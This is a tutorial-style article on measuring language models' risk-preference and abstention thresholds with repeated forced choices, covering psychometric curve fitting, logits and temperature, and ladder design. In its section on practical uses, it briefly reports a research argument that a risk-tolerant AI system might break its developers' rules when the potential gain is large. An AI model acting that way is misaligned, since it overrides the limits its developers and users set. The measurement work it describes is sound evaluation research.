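# Measuring confidence and preference thresholds in language models with repeated forced choices

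## What a threshold is and how forced choices measure it

A threshold is the value of a graded quantity at which a chooser switches from one option to another. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical quantities to people's judgments, has measured thresholds since Gustav Fechner's work in 1860. Examples include how bright a light must be for someone to see it and how much heavier one weight must be than another for someone to notice the difference. A common method asks a person the same two-option question many times at several levels of brightness or weight, then fits a curve to the answers. Researchers now use this method on large language models, with questions about gambles as well as pictures.

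*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) had a series of OpenAI models and four leading models of 2026 choose between N tokens for sure and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, otherwise nothing. The tokens were play money with no value outside the game. The sure payment ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and each model faced each amount 50 times, for a total of 550 choices per way of asking. Economists do much the same with people. In *I Choose For You* (2026), participants practise on a list where they choose in every row between a 50% chance of 20 dollars and a sure amount, which ranges from 0 to 20 dollars.

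Each value of N is a level, and the eleven values form the ladder. At 5 tokens most choosers prefer the gamble, which pays 10 on average; at 15 nearly any chooser takes the sure payment. The threshold, or indifference point, is the amount in between at which the model picks the two options equally often. When one of the options is a gamble, economists call the threshold the certainty equivalent, meaning the sure amount a chooser values the same as the gamble.

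A risk-neutral chooser, who considers only the average payout, is indifferent between the gamble and a sure payment of 10 tokens, while a risk-averse one is indifferent at a lower payment. Mikaelson and colleagues found an average certainty equivalent of 7.57 for GPT-4.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. They count 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, which makes sense because the ladder has no level between 9 and 10. A model that always gambles at 9 and always takes the sure payment at 10 switches somewhere between the two, and the fitted curve puts the switch near the middle.

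The threshold doesn't measure how abruptly a model switches. One model might gamble every time at 8 and never at 10, while another shifts gradually from mostly gambling to mostly declining across the whole ladder, and both can have a threshold of 9. The transition width measures this difference.

The level can also be the prize in a gamble instead of a sure payment. In one series from *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), the first option is always a 30% chance of 40 dollars, otherwise 10. The second is a 10% chance of a prize that rises over fourteen rows from 68 to 1,700 dollars, otherwise 5. A chooser that maximized average payout would switch to the second option once the prize passed 145 dollars, between the sixth and seventh rows.

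### The psychometric function

The psychometric function gives the probability of choosing one option at each level. For the running example, let p(x) be the probability that the model takes the sure payment when that payment is x tokens:

p(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F((x − α)/s), where F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

F is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. Other S-shaped curves would also work, and the cumulative normal is a common choice.

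The parameter α sets the curve's position along the ladder, and therefore the threshold. The transition width s sets how gradually the choice probability changes. The probability goes from 25% to 75% over about 2.2 × s, which is roughly one token for a model with s = 0.5 and more than four for a model with s = 2.

The other two parameters describe choices that have nothing to do with the level. The floor, γ, is the probability that the model takes the sure payment even when the payment is absurdly small. The shortfall at the top, λ, is the probability that it gambles even when the sure payment is absurdly large. Together they make up the lapse rate. Three made-up models with α = 9 show the effect of each:

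| Probability of taking the sure payment | 7 tokens | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5, no lapses | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| s = 2, no lapses | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| s = 0.5, γ = λ = 0.05 | 7% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 93% |

If γ and λ differ, α is not exactly the level at which the model chooses each option half the time. For example, with γ = 0 and λ = 0.1, the model takes the sure payment 45% of the time at α and reaches 50% about 0.22 × s above it. This difference is small when the switch is abrupt.

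Leaving lapses out of the formula causes larger errors. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, describe an observer who has done 299 trials of a detection task, with a perfect score at the brightest level. On the last trial, the observer blinks and guesses wrong. If the formula requires the curve to reach 100%, that one answer cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560, because only a flatter curve can accommodate a miss at an easy level. If the lapse rate λ can be as high as 0.06, the slope is 1.062, almost unchanged.

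The traditional explanation for the S-shape of choices is noise. A person's impression of a weight varies from one lift to the next, so near the threshold the lighter weight sometimes feels heavier. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, derives the same shape from economics by assuming that telling neighbouring levels apart takes effort and that the chooser makes this effort only when it is worthwhile. Zhang also points out an ambiguity that applies to language models too. Someone may turn down a good offer because they find it unattractive or because they misjudged it, and a single refusal cannot show which.

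### Why psychophysics prefers forced choice to yes or no

The most direct way to find a detection threshold is to show a faint light and ask whether the person saw it. But a "yes" depends both on how well the person can tell light from no light and on how strong an impression they need before saying yes. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s, calls the first sensitivity and the second the criterion. According to the National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias*, the criterion changes with the instructions, how often a signal is present, and the consequences of each kind of error. Each of these would shift a threshold based on yes/no answers without changing what the eye can do.

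The entry on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example in which two people see 25 faces, then look at 50 faces, half of them new, and say which ones they saw before. The first person recognizes 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The second recognizes 98% of the old faces and mistakes 50% of the new ones for old. Averaged over old and new faces, the first person scores 84% and the second 74%, so the first seems to have the better memory.

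Sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. It is about 2 for both people, so their memories are equally good. The criterion, written c, is −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. It is 0 for the first person and about −1 for the second, who says "old" on much weaker evidence.

In a forced choice, the experimenter shows two intervals or two places, one with the light and one without, and asks which had it. The observer can't answer "I'm not sure" and picks whichever gave the stronger impression, so nobody has to decide how strong an impression deserves a yes. Bedggood, Ahmad and colleagues (2020), in *Are you sure?*, call forced choice the gold standard for accurate thresholds, but note that a stable threshold takes about twice as many trials as yes/no testing. Half of all blind guesses are right,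 so each answer carries less information.

Those lucky guesses also change which point on the curve is the threshold. An observer who sees nothing still scores 50%, so a detection experiment fixes γ, the curve's lower limit, at 0.5 and takes the 75% point as the threshold, as a teaching page from Hanover College explains. The gamble has no correct answer, so its curve runs from near 0 to near 1 and the threshold is the 50% point. Someone who fits the gamble with a routine from vision research without changing γ will get the wrong threshold.

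Louis Thurstone extended the method from sensations to preferences in 1927. If 60% of people pick brand B over brand A, that percentage determines how far apart the two brands are on a preference scale, just as the percentage of mistakes in comparing two weights determines how far apart they are on a scale of sensation. Forced choice is useful for preferences for the same reason as for sensations. Suppose an experimenter offers a language model a gamble or a sure payment and asks, "Would you accept this gamble?" If training has made the model quick to agree, it will say yes to more gambles, and its apparent threshold will shift even though its preference between the gamble and the sure payment hasn't changed. Asking the model to choose between the two removes the effect of its tendency to agree.

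Forced choices are still open to position bias, a tendency to favor one interval or one place on the page, as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* notes. A language model can similarly favor the letter A or whichever option comes first. Experimenters swap the order and the labels to cancel these biases.

### What a language model does when it chooses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a single letter. These text tokens are unrelated to the play money in the game. To write the next piece, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every text token in its vocabulary. The software divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, turns the results into probabilities and uses them to draw one text token at random. Low temperatures concentrate the draws on the highest scores. Greedy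 decoding always takes the text token with the highest score.

Suppose the prompt labels the sure payment A and the gamble B, and the model answers with one letter. If every other text token has negligible probability, the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−D/T)), where T is the temperature and D is the logit difference, the score of A minus the score of B. This is the logistic function again. If D also rises linearly with the sure payment x, by k per token of play money, then p(x) = F((x − α)/s) with s = T/k. Halving the temperature halves the transition width but does not change the threshold. Under greedy decoding, the curve becomes a step.

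When a model answers directly, the experimenter can use the sampling temperature to control part of what a psychologist would read as noise in the observer. A transition width means little unless the temperature is reported with it. Mikaelson and colleagues ran all their stability tests at a temperature of 1.0.

With access to the logits, one call gives the probability that would otherwise take dozens of repeats to estimate. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to a model that takes images as well as text, reading both the choice and a graded measure of evidence from the scores of the answer tokens. In one task, which requires a choice between angular and round, the switch point on the stimulus scale is 0.73 for Qwen and 0.38 for Gemma 3. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) uses the size of the logit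 difference as a proxy for confidence in the decision.

Calls to a model are normally stateless, meaning the model works only from the text in the current call. That text includes nothing from earlier calls unless the experimenter adds it, so an experimenter can repeat a question by sending the same prompt in a fresh context. This isn't possible with people, because they remember the last question. Putting all eleven sure payments into one prompt, like the economists' list, removes this advantage. Mikaelson and colleagues tried both separate prompts and a single list.

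Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Sampling then happens over hundreds of tokens, and the reasoning often settles the choice before the model reaches the letter. The logits for the letter depend on that particular chain of reasoning, so s = T/k no longer describes the curve. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* avoids this by telling the model to output only a label, without reasoning. Mikaelson and colleagues compared the two conditions on the OpenAI series and found that the early generations were closer to risk neutrality when they reasoned first. They left that comparison out for the 2026 models, several of which do not let users switch reasoning off.

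### Confidence thresholds and preference thresholds

Evaluators use the method to measure two kinds of threshold. For a preference threshold, the level is an amount of something and the result is an exchange rate, such as nine tokens for the gamble in the running example. For a confidence threshold, the level is a probability of being right. The main case is the abstention threshold, the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer and to abstain.

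Vision researchers have measured a similar threshold in people. Bedggood and colleagues had five volunteers say which of two intervals contained a spot of light and whether they were "absolutely certain". Each volunteer's answers gave one curve for detection and one for certainty. The two curves had nearly the same slope, but certainty required a slightly brighter spot.

An abstention threshold is a criterion in the sense of signal detection theory. Forced choice was designed to remove the criterion from detection experiments, but here the criterion is the quantity to measure. The measurement must not depend on the model's sensitivity, meaning how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

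The payoffs in a decision determine where the confidence threshold should be. In one kind of prompt from *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), an intervention costs 100 and averts a loss of 100/p\*. If p\* is 0.25, the loss is 400, and intervening makes sense only if the loss is more than 25% likely. The researchers ask for the model's probability five times in a separate context that mentions no actions or payoffs, and average the answers. They can then compare the model's choices with those its own estimate implies.

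Thresholds are useful in practice because developers increasingly let models act for people under uncertainty. Mikaelson and colleagues argue that an agent serves its user badly if it takes more or less risk than the user would, and that a risk-tolerant system might break its developers' rules when the possible gain is large enough. Because a threshold is in known units, evaluators can compare it with the user's own preference or with the threshold of last year's model. A single question at one level cannot locate the threshold, since a model that takes 12 sure tokens over the gamble could have its threshold at 6 or at 11.

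### Five assumptions borrowed from work on people

Reading a threshold off a fitted curve relies on five assumptions about the chooser, which come from the psychologists and economists who developed the method to study people.

1. Choices change monotonically with the level. Each increase in the sure payment makes the model more likely to take it, or at least no less likely. A model that accepted 8 tokens, refused 11 and accepted 14 would have several crossing points, and a single α would describe none of them.

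2. Repeats are independent draws. Fifty answers at one level count as fifty separate pieces of evidence, like fifty tosses of one coin. Psychologists mostly assume this without looking. Fründ, Wichmann and Macke (2014), in *Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions*, found that 1 of 54 relevant articles had checked and corrected for it. Their own trained observers did let earlier trials influence later ones, though the thresholds and slopes barely changed as a result.

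3. The chooser stays the same over time. People learn, tire and lose interest. Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann (2011), in *Inference for psychometric functions in the presence of nonstationary behavior*, showed by simulation that such drift makes the calculated uncertainty around a threshold too small, and that collecting more trials does not repair it. Models do not get tired, but a company can replace the model behind an unchanged product name halfway through an experiment.

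4. Irrelevant wording does not move the threshold. "A 50% chance of 20 tokens" and "5 in 10 times you receive 20 tokens" describe the same gamble, so both should give the same certainty equivalent. Deciding which changes count as irrelevant is a judgment the experimenter has to make. Mikaelson and colleagues include, for example, an added sentence saying that a financial advisor will review the answer.

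5. One scale lies behind choices about different pairs. This is Thurstone's idea, and economists know a general form of it as the random utility model: each option has a score, chance adds some noise, and the chooser takes the higher total. It makes predictions that can fail. If a model is indifferent between the gamble and 9 sure tokens, and also between the gamble and some third option, it should be indifferent between the third option and 9 tokens.

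## What varies when a model is asked the same question again

When a person answers the same question differently on two occasions, psychologists attribute the difference to noise inside the observer. In the standard model, a stimulus supplies evidence Δ, which is positive if it favors one answer and negative if it favors the other. The observer perceives a noisy version of this evidence, d = Δ + ε, where the error ε takes a new value on every trial, and answers according to the sign of d. Without ε, a person would always answer a given question the same way, and the psychometric function would jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold.

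A language model has no noise term ε, because the network computes the same logits whenever it is given the same text. Its answers can still vary, either because the software samples tokens at random from those logits or because the experimenter changes the prompt. Both sources of variation can produce a smooth S-shaped curve, but the curves mean different things.

### One reading in place of many repeats

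When a model answers at once with the letter A or B, its logistic curve follows from the way the software turns logits into probabilities. At temperature T, text token i has the probability

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

where z_i is the logit of that token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B cancels the sum and leaves e^(D/T), where D is the logit difference z_A − z_B. If the experimenter counts only answers of A or B, the two probabilities add up to 1, so

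p(A) = e^(D/T) / (1 + e^(D/T)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/T)) = σ(D/T)

Here σ is the logistic function, the F of the psychometric function.

When D = 0, p(A) is one half at every temperature, so the threshold does not depend on T. This is true whatever the shape of D between levels, but the formula for the transition width, s = T/k, holds only if D rises linearly. As T approaches zero, D/T goes to plus or minus infinity, so greedy decoding gives a step. A greedy answer therefore shows only which side of the threshold a level is on, and repeating the question adds no information.

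The formula also shows why sampling is an inefficient way to measure the probability of a model's less likely answer. Suppose a model gives an option a 10% probability at a temperature of 1. Then D is about −2.2, and at a temperature of 0.7 the option's probability drops to σ(−3.14), or about 4%. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) puts the chance that such an option never appears in five samples at 81%. At a temperature of 1 it would be 59%. The experimenter can compute the 10% exactly from the logits, along with the answer frequencies at any other temperature.

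*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) used this shortcut on five models. Each model saw two short descriptions of wrongdoing, labelled 1 and 2, and was asked for the number of the worse one. The researchers read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first text token, instead of collecting answers, and rescaled them to add up to 1. The two labels together held on average between 98.4% and 99.99% of the probability, depending on the model, so the rescaling discarded little.

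The shortcut has two conditions. First, the answer must be a single text token, as *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) points out, so the shortcut works for a letter but not for an explanation. Second, the software must draw from the full distribution. Many services offer settings called top-p and top-k, which discard unlikely text tokens before the draw, so the rarer answer can have a probability of zero even though D is finite.

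### When repeats are independent

When researchers can't read the logits, they have to estimate the probability of each answer by repeating the question. A person's repeated answers may not be independent, but those of a model that answers directly are, as long as each repeat uses a fresh context and the prompt, settings and model stay the same. Each repeat then gives A with probability σ(D/T), where D is the logit of A minus the logit of B and T is the temperature.

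Repeated answers can easily fail to be independent by accident. If the experimenter asks the question fifty times in one conversation, every answer after the first depends on the ones before it. If the experimenter's software reuses stored responses for identical requests, or fixes the random seed, the fifty answers are one answer copied fifty times. Greedy decoding has the same problem, and a result such as "50 out of 50" then suggests much more certainty than the data support.

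Hosted models add a small amount of noise even when run greedily, which should give the same result every time. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran models greedily on the same question several times. Whether the answer was correct changed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, because the servers do not reproduce their arithmetic exactly. This affects a model most when it is close to its threshold, since a tiny change in D can flip its sign.

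Five thousand independent repeats of one prompt would give a precise estimate of p(A) for that wording, but would not show how the model responds to a different wording.

### Why the shortcut fails for models that reason first

When a model reasons first, the logits for the letter depend on the reasoning r, so the probability of A is an average over all the chains of reasoning the model might have written:

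p(A) = Σ_r P(r) · σ(D_r/T)

For most chains σ(D_r/T) is close to 0 or 1, so the logits after one chain show only what that chain concluded. Estimating how often the model would conclude something else requires sampling more chains.

The temperature now acts on P(r) as well, which can move the threshold. Suppose a model opens its reasoning in one of three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% at a temperature of 1. The most common opening always leads to the sure payment, and the other two always lead to the gamble, so the model takes the sure payment 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes the most common opening more likely, which raises this share to 47% at a temperature of 0.5, 61% at 0.25 and 100% under greedy decoding. At this level, the model is therefore below its threshold at a temperature of 0.5 and above it at 0.25.

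*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* measures graded confidence in a reasoning model, Google's Gemini Flash 3, by cutting off its reasoning at 90% of the full length and asking for the answer then, before the logits become extreme. Accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full reasoning. This method measures confidence for one chain of reasoning, but it does not sample the other chains the model could have written.

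Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in all five models. This makes their measurements valid for that configuration, but many users never encounter it. They note that models allowed to elaborate sometimes reach different conclusions.

The choice isn't always available. Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models because they do not expose token probabilities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, reasoning is always on in these two models, and a request to disable it returns an error. Prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer for it, also returns an error. Developers must leave out the temperature, top-p and top-k settings. Asking for a direct answer in the prompt doesn't reliably prevent reasoning either, since in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort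 or above.

Access to logprobs, the logarithms of the token probabilities, is less uniform across OpenAI's models. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for models in the GPT-5 series. However, a user in the same thread got logprobs from GPT-5.1, and Wasson and colleagues got them from GPT-5.2 in early 2026 with reasoning disabled.

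With a model like Fable 5.2, then, an experimenter has to count answers, as a psychologist does. Reasoning counts toward the limit on output length, so a request capped at a few tokens can end before any letter appears. The effort setting, which controls how deeply the model reasons, defaults to high on Fable 5.2 and to medium on Claude Opus 5.5, so comparing their thresholds at the default settings means comparing two effort levels as well as two models.

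### Many examples in place of noise

An experimenter can also get a smooth curve without any random draws, by varying the stimulus in ways that shouldn't matter. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* uses many generated images at each level of difficulty, and the differences between them stand in for ε.

They used three visual tasks:

- Contrast: the model sees two patches of random noise side by side and says which has the higher contrast. Every image has new noise.
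- Size: the model sees two circles, one above the other, and says which is larger. Each circle moves by up to 6 pixels in either direction from image to image.
- Shape: the model sees a rounded square and says whether it is more angular or more round. Its size and position vary slightly.

Suppose that D for a given image is k times the signed strength of the evidence plus a contribution from the irrelevant details, which has a standard deviation of ν across images. The model picks the answer with the higher logit. Near the boundary, the irrelevant details push D above zero for some images and below it for others, and the share of images with D above zero rises smoothly with the signed strength of the evidence. The width of the resulting curve is proportional to ν/k and does not depend on the temperature.

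The researchers wanted to know whether D behaves like d in the standard model of a noisy observer. If it does, the probability that an answer is right can be worked out from the size of D, rather than D merely correlating with accuracy. They tested for four signatures of this behavior.

1. The share of choices for an answer rises steadily as the evidence for it gets stronger.
2. D itself rises steadily with the evidence.
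3. Among images of equal difficulty, answers with a larger |D| are more often right.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, |D| rises for right answers and falls for wrong ones.

The last of these is the least obvious. Mistakes on easy images should come with low confidence, because when the evidence strongly favors the right answer, only an unusually large error can push d across the boundary, and d will usually land just past it. When confidence is plotted against difficulty, the lines for right and wrong answers spread apart as the images get easier, so researchers call the pattern a folded X.

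Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, showed all four signatures in all three tasks. In the contrast task, for example, |D| rose with the evidence at a slope of 8.08 for right answers and fell at a slope of 1.11 for wrong ones. But its threshold in the size task was biased toward ABOVE. An unbiased observer would choose ABOVE and BELOW equally often when the circles are the same size. Qwen did so only when the lower circle's radius was nearly 6% larger (about +0.080 on the experiment's scale, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the radii). With equal circles, the fitted curve has it choosing BELOW only about 12.5% of the time.

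The curve does not show whether this bias comes from a preference for the word ABOVE, for the option listed first in the prompt, or for the upper circle itself. In the contrast task, the researchers swapped the two answer letters on half of the trials to separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a side. But in the size task, the answers were the words themselves, always in the same order.

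Results for the other models were more mixed. Gemma 3 12B had an even larger shift in the size task, +0.099. In the contrast task, |D| for its wrong answers stayed flat instead of falling, although larger |D| still went with higher accuracy at equal difficulty. Gemma 4 12B got 50.9% in the size task, close to guessing, because its bias outweighed the evidence, and the researchers excluded that result. Gemini Flash 3, read at the 90% cut, showed the signatures in the contrast task.

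The third and fourth signatures also held when the model had to answer from memory instead of from pictures. The researchers asked Qwen which of two cities had the larger population, for 50,000 pairs. It was right only 61.8% of the time, and its psychometric function was shallow. The ratio of the true populations is a poor guide to what the model recalls about two cities, so a large difference on the ladder might be a small difference in the model's evidence. A wide transition can mean that the ladder doesn't match whatever the model is responding to.

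The fourth signature disappeared in CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects in them. The researchers blurred the scenes to make the questions harder. |D| still helped predict which answers were right after they accounted for the blur. But for wrong answers it stayed roughly flat in three of the four tests and rose in the fourth, Qwen's counting task. The researchers don't count this as evidence against the noisy-observer model, because blur removes information without favoring either answer, and nobody knows what the model's evidence looks like in such a task. That is reasonable, but it limits the strictest test to tasks where the experimenter already knows what the evidence is.

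A preference has no right answer, so the third and fourth signatures don't apply to a choice between a sure payment of nine tokens and a gamble. The first two still apply and are easy to check. As the sure payment rises, the model should choose it more often, and the logit difference in its favor should increase.

### Temperature and longer answers

In signal detection theory, changing the payoffs shifts a person's criterion but not their sensitivity. Temperature seems to be a similar control for a model, since it changes how evidence becomes an answer without changing the logits. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether temperature also shifts the criterion but not sensitivity.

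Cacioli had three small models answer 8,000 trivia and search-engine questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for 168,000 trials. He measured the strength of the evidence by the average log-probability per text token of the model's written answer. He measured sensitivity by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If temperature only shifts the criterion, the AUC should stay the same, and Cacioli decided in advance to count a change of up to 0.016 as no change.

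The AUC rose with temperature for every model on both sets of questions, by between 0.071 and 0.146. The criterion moved as well. These are the results on the trivia questions:

| Model | AUC at T = 0.1 | AUC at T = 2.0 | Criterion at T = 0.1 | Criterion at T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.738 | 0.809 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.620 | 0.764 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
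| Llama-3-8B base | 0.751 | 0.857 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

Sensitivity improved at high temperatures because the models' mistakes became easier to detect. Accuracy fell everywhere, and for the Llama base model it dropped from 59.2% to 33.6%. A high temperature makes the software draw improbable tokens more often. The resulting answers have low scores and many are wrong, so they are easy to tell apart from the good ones.

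This doesn't contradict the result that the threshold is independent of temperature. In a forced choice with a one-letter answer, both options are in the prompt and the model computes D before the software draws a letter. Cacioli's models wrote their own answers of several tokens, so the temperature changed the answer whose confidence he was measuring. In a psychologist's terms, changing the criterion also changed the stimulus. A chain of reasoning before the letter causes the same problem.

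Cacioli also scored fixed answers, which removes the random draw. In most cases the correct answer scored no higher than the wrong answer the model had written, because a model gives high probability to its own wording. Wrong answers picked at random were much easier to separate from the right ones. The probability of a whole phrase therefore depends on both how true it is and how closely it matches the model's own wording, which is a good reason to measure a threshold by having the model choose between labels.

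Some caution is needed with the absolute numbers. A hand check of 1,200 judgments found that the automatic scorer missed 30% of matches and marked those answers wrong. All three models are also small, with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. But all six comparisons showed a rise, and it was at least four times the margin Cacioli had set.

### Repeats, exemplars or wording variants

Repeating a prompt measures how often the model chooses A when it is sent exactly that text. This matters to a developer whose product uses a fixed prompt, and if the model answers directly, one reading of the logits is enough. Using different exemplars, such as several images at each level of contrast, shows the stimulus strength at which the model generally switches its choice, and how much irrelevant detail makes the switch more gradual. For the gamble, the exemplars could be other gambles with the same odds and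 different prizes, with the sure payment scaled to match. They would show whether a certainty equivalent of 9 out of 20 tokens reflects a general attitude to risk or something about those particular numbers.

Varying the wording of a question tests whether the threshold depends on the choice itself or on how the choice is described. For most claims about what a model prefers, this variation matters more than the variation between repeats, and it's often larger. Faghih and colleagues had four models answer about 400 questions in seven equivalent wordings each, with five samples per wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers differed in correctness more often when the wordings were different than when they were the same. For Qwen-3 8B, on questions that invite common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for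 the same wording. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers had little room to differ in correctness.

Rewording an instruction can change a model's answers much more than repeating it does. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score progress on a task from a series of images. It reports an average standard deviation of 0.09 across ten repeated calls and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction.

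The first result measures right and wrong answers and the second measures scores, so neither is about thresholds. Wasson and colleagues come closer because they measured the exact probabilities of choices, which have no sampling error. When they reversed the order of the two descriptions, the implied ranking of moral principles, or the places where no ranking fitted, changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. The exact probability for one prompt therefore did not reliably predict the same choice with its options swapped.

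An experimenter who pools answers across wordings, say ten wordings with five repeats each, should record which wording produced each answer. Treating them as fifty independent answers to one question understates the uncertainty around the threshold. How to divide a fixed number of queries between wordings and repeats depends on how much each contributes to the spread.

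## Choosing levels, placing trials and fitting the curve

An experimenter has to choose which levels to ask about before dividing queries between wordings and repeats. Mikaelson and colleagues used a fixed ladder of eleven sure payments, chosen in advance, and asked about each one equally often. Psychologists often use adaptive placement instead, in which software picks each new level from the answers so far, so that most questions fall near the threshold. How many queries this saves depends on how precise a fixed ladder already is.

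### Fixed ladders

A ladder has to extend past the threshold on both sides, so it helps to run a small pilot first to find roughly where the threshold is. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) asked models whether a user should accept a payment for waiting an hour. The researchers first tried 20, 30 and 40 dollars, with five repeats in each of ten countries. They then compared ladders of 20, 49 and 100 steps. The 49-step and 100-step ladders gave very similar results, and the 49-step ladder cost less.

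The results were less steady near the top of the ladder. For Afghanistan, Claude Haiku 4.5's threshold was 24.90 dollars with 20 evenly spaced steps and 23.50 with 49. With 100 steps, it was above the ladder's maximum of 25 dollars. When a threshold is this close to the last level, it makes sense to extend the ladder.

Even spacing works if the transition width is about the same everywhere on the ladder. Equal ratios between levels usually work better for a quantity with a wide range, such as a prize that rises from $68 to $1,700, because a $10 gap matters a lot at $68 and hardly at all at $1,700.

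Levels designed for people can be too coarse for models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave models a standard 27-question form with choices between money now and more money later. The answers give a discount rate, which is higher when the respondent is more impatient. Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude all scored exactly 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for a human control group. The models' scores were probably identical because the form can return only a limited set of values. The study also used its own method to probe beyond the form.

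When levels are descriptions instead of numbers, a step between them can change more than the intended property. For example, if a ladder of job offers goes from "a short commute" to "no commute", the second offer also implies working from home, so a model's switch might have nothing to do with travel time. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) checks for this in ladders of seven descriptions. For each pair of neighbors, a language model judges ten times whether the step changes only the intended property. A pair passes if at least eight verdicts are clean and the result is unlikely by chance, with a cutoff of 5%. Eight or more clean verdicts would occur by chance 5.5% of the time, so in practice a pair needs nine. The judge is also a model and could overlook the same things as the model under test, but the check takes only 60 calls per ladder.

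### A worked fit

Suppose a model chooses between the gamble (a 50% chance of 20 tokens) and sure payments of 5 to 15 tokens, with 50 repeats at each level. The second column of the table shows how often it takes the sure payment. The counts are made up and lie closer to a smooth curve than real ones would.

| Sure payment | Times taken, of 50 | Log-odds | Fitted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −3.89 | 0.8 |
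| 6 | 2 | −3.18 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 6 | −1.99 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 13 | −1.05 | 13.2 |
| 9 | 25 | 0 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 37 | 1.05 | 36.9 |
| 11 | 44 | 1.99 | 44.4 |
| 12 | 48 | 3.18 | 47.9 |
| 13 | 49 | 3.89 | 49.2 |
| 14 | 50 | infinite | 49.7 |
| 15 | 50 | infinite | 49.9 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of sure choices to gambles. For a logistic curve without lapses, they equal (x − α)/s at level x, which is a straight line. Here the line crosses zero at 9 and rises by about 1 per token, so α is about 9 and s is about 1.

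Reading the table this way is fine for a first look, but levels 14 and 15 have no finite log-odds, and the points near the ends rest on one or two answers each. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which finds the α and s that make the observed counts most probable. If the model takes the sure payment k times out of n at level x, the software maximizes

ℓ(α, s) = Σ [k · ln p(x) + (n − k) · ln(1 − p(x))]

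where the sum runs over the levels. For these counts, it gives α = 8.99 and s = 0.97.

The uncertainty in α also has a simple approximation. Each answer at level x contributes information about α equal to p(1 − p)/s², which is largest at the threshold, where p is one half, and almost zero at the ends. To get the total, add p(1 − p) over all levels. The area under the curve p(1 − p) is exactly s, so if the levels are a gap Δ apart, the sum is about s/Δ. With n answers at each level, the total information is n/(s·Δ), and the standard error is one over its square root:

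SE(α) ≈ √(s·Δ/n)

With s = 1, Δ = 1 and n = 50, the standard error is about 0.14 tokens, which matches the full calculation. A 95% interval for the threshold runs from about 8.7 to 9.3. If a second model had the same transition width and a threshold half a token higher, the gap between the thresholds would be 2.5 times the standard error of their difference.

The approximation holds as long as s is at least about half of Δ and the ladder covers the whole transition. Under it, halving the standard error takes four times as many repeats. For a fixed total number of queries, the spacing of the levels doesn't affect the precision of α, so twenty-two levels half a token apart with 25 repeats each give the same precision as eleven levels one token apart with 50 repeats each. If in doubt, more levels are a better choice than more repeats, because a finer ladder is much more useful if the model switches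 abruptly.

When the shape of the curve is in doubt, an experimenter can use resampling to check whether the number of trials is sufficient. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) did this with earlier data from ten models. The researchers drew simulated datasets of different sizes from the real one, re-estimated the parameters each time, and compared the standard errors. Going from their chosen size to the largest one reduced the standard error by a median of only 0.5% of the parameter's value. The maximum reduction was 15.9%, and the largest reductions came from models whose choices the fitted equation described worst.

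In curves other than the logistic, α may not be the 50% point. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) asked models whether they could detect a pattern at 160 levels of contrast, and fitted a Weibull curve, P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β). This curve reaches 63% at c = α, so the researchers calculated the 50% point separately.

### Staircases

A staircase is the simplest form of adaptive placement. For the gamble, a one-up one-down staircase works like this:

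1. Start with a sure payment well above the likely threshold, such as 12 tokens.
2. If the model takes the sure payment, lower it by one token for the next question. If the model gambles, raise it by one.
3. Note each reversal, meaning each level at which the direction changes.
4. Stop after a set number of reversals and average them, leaving out the early ones.

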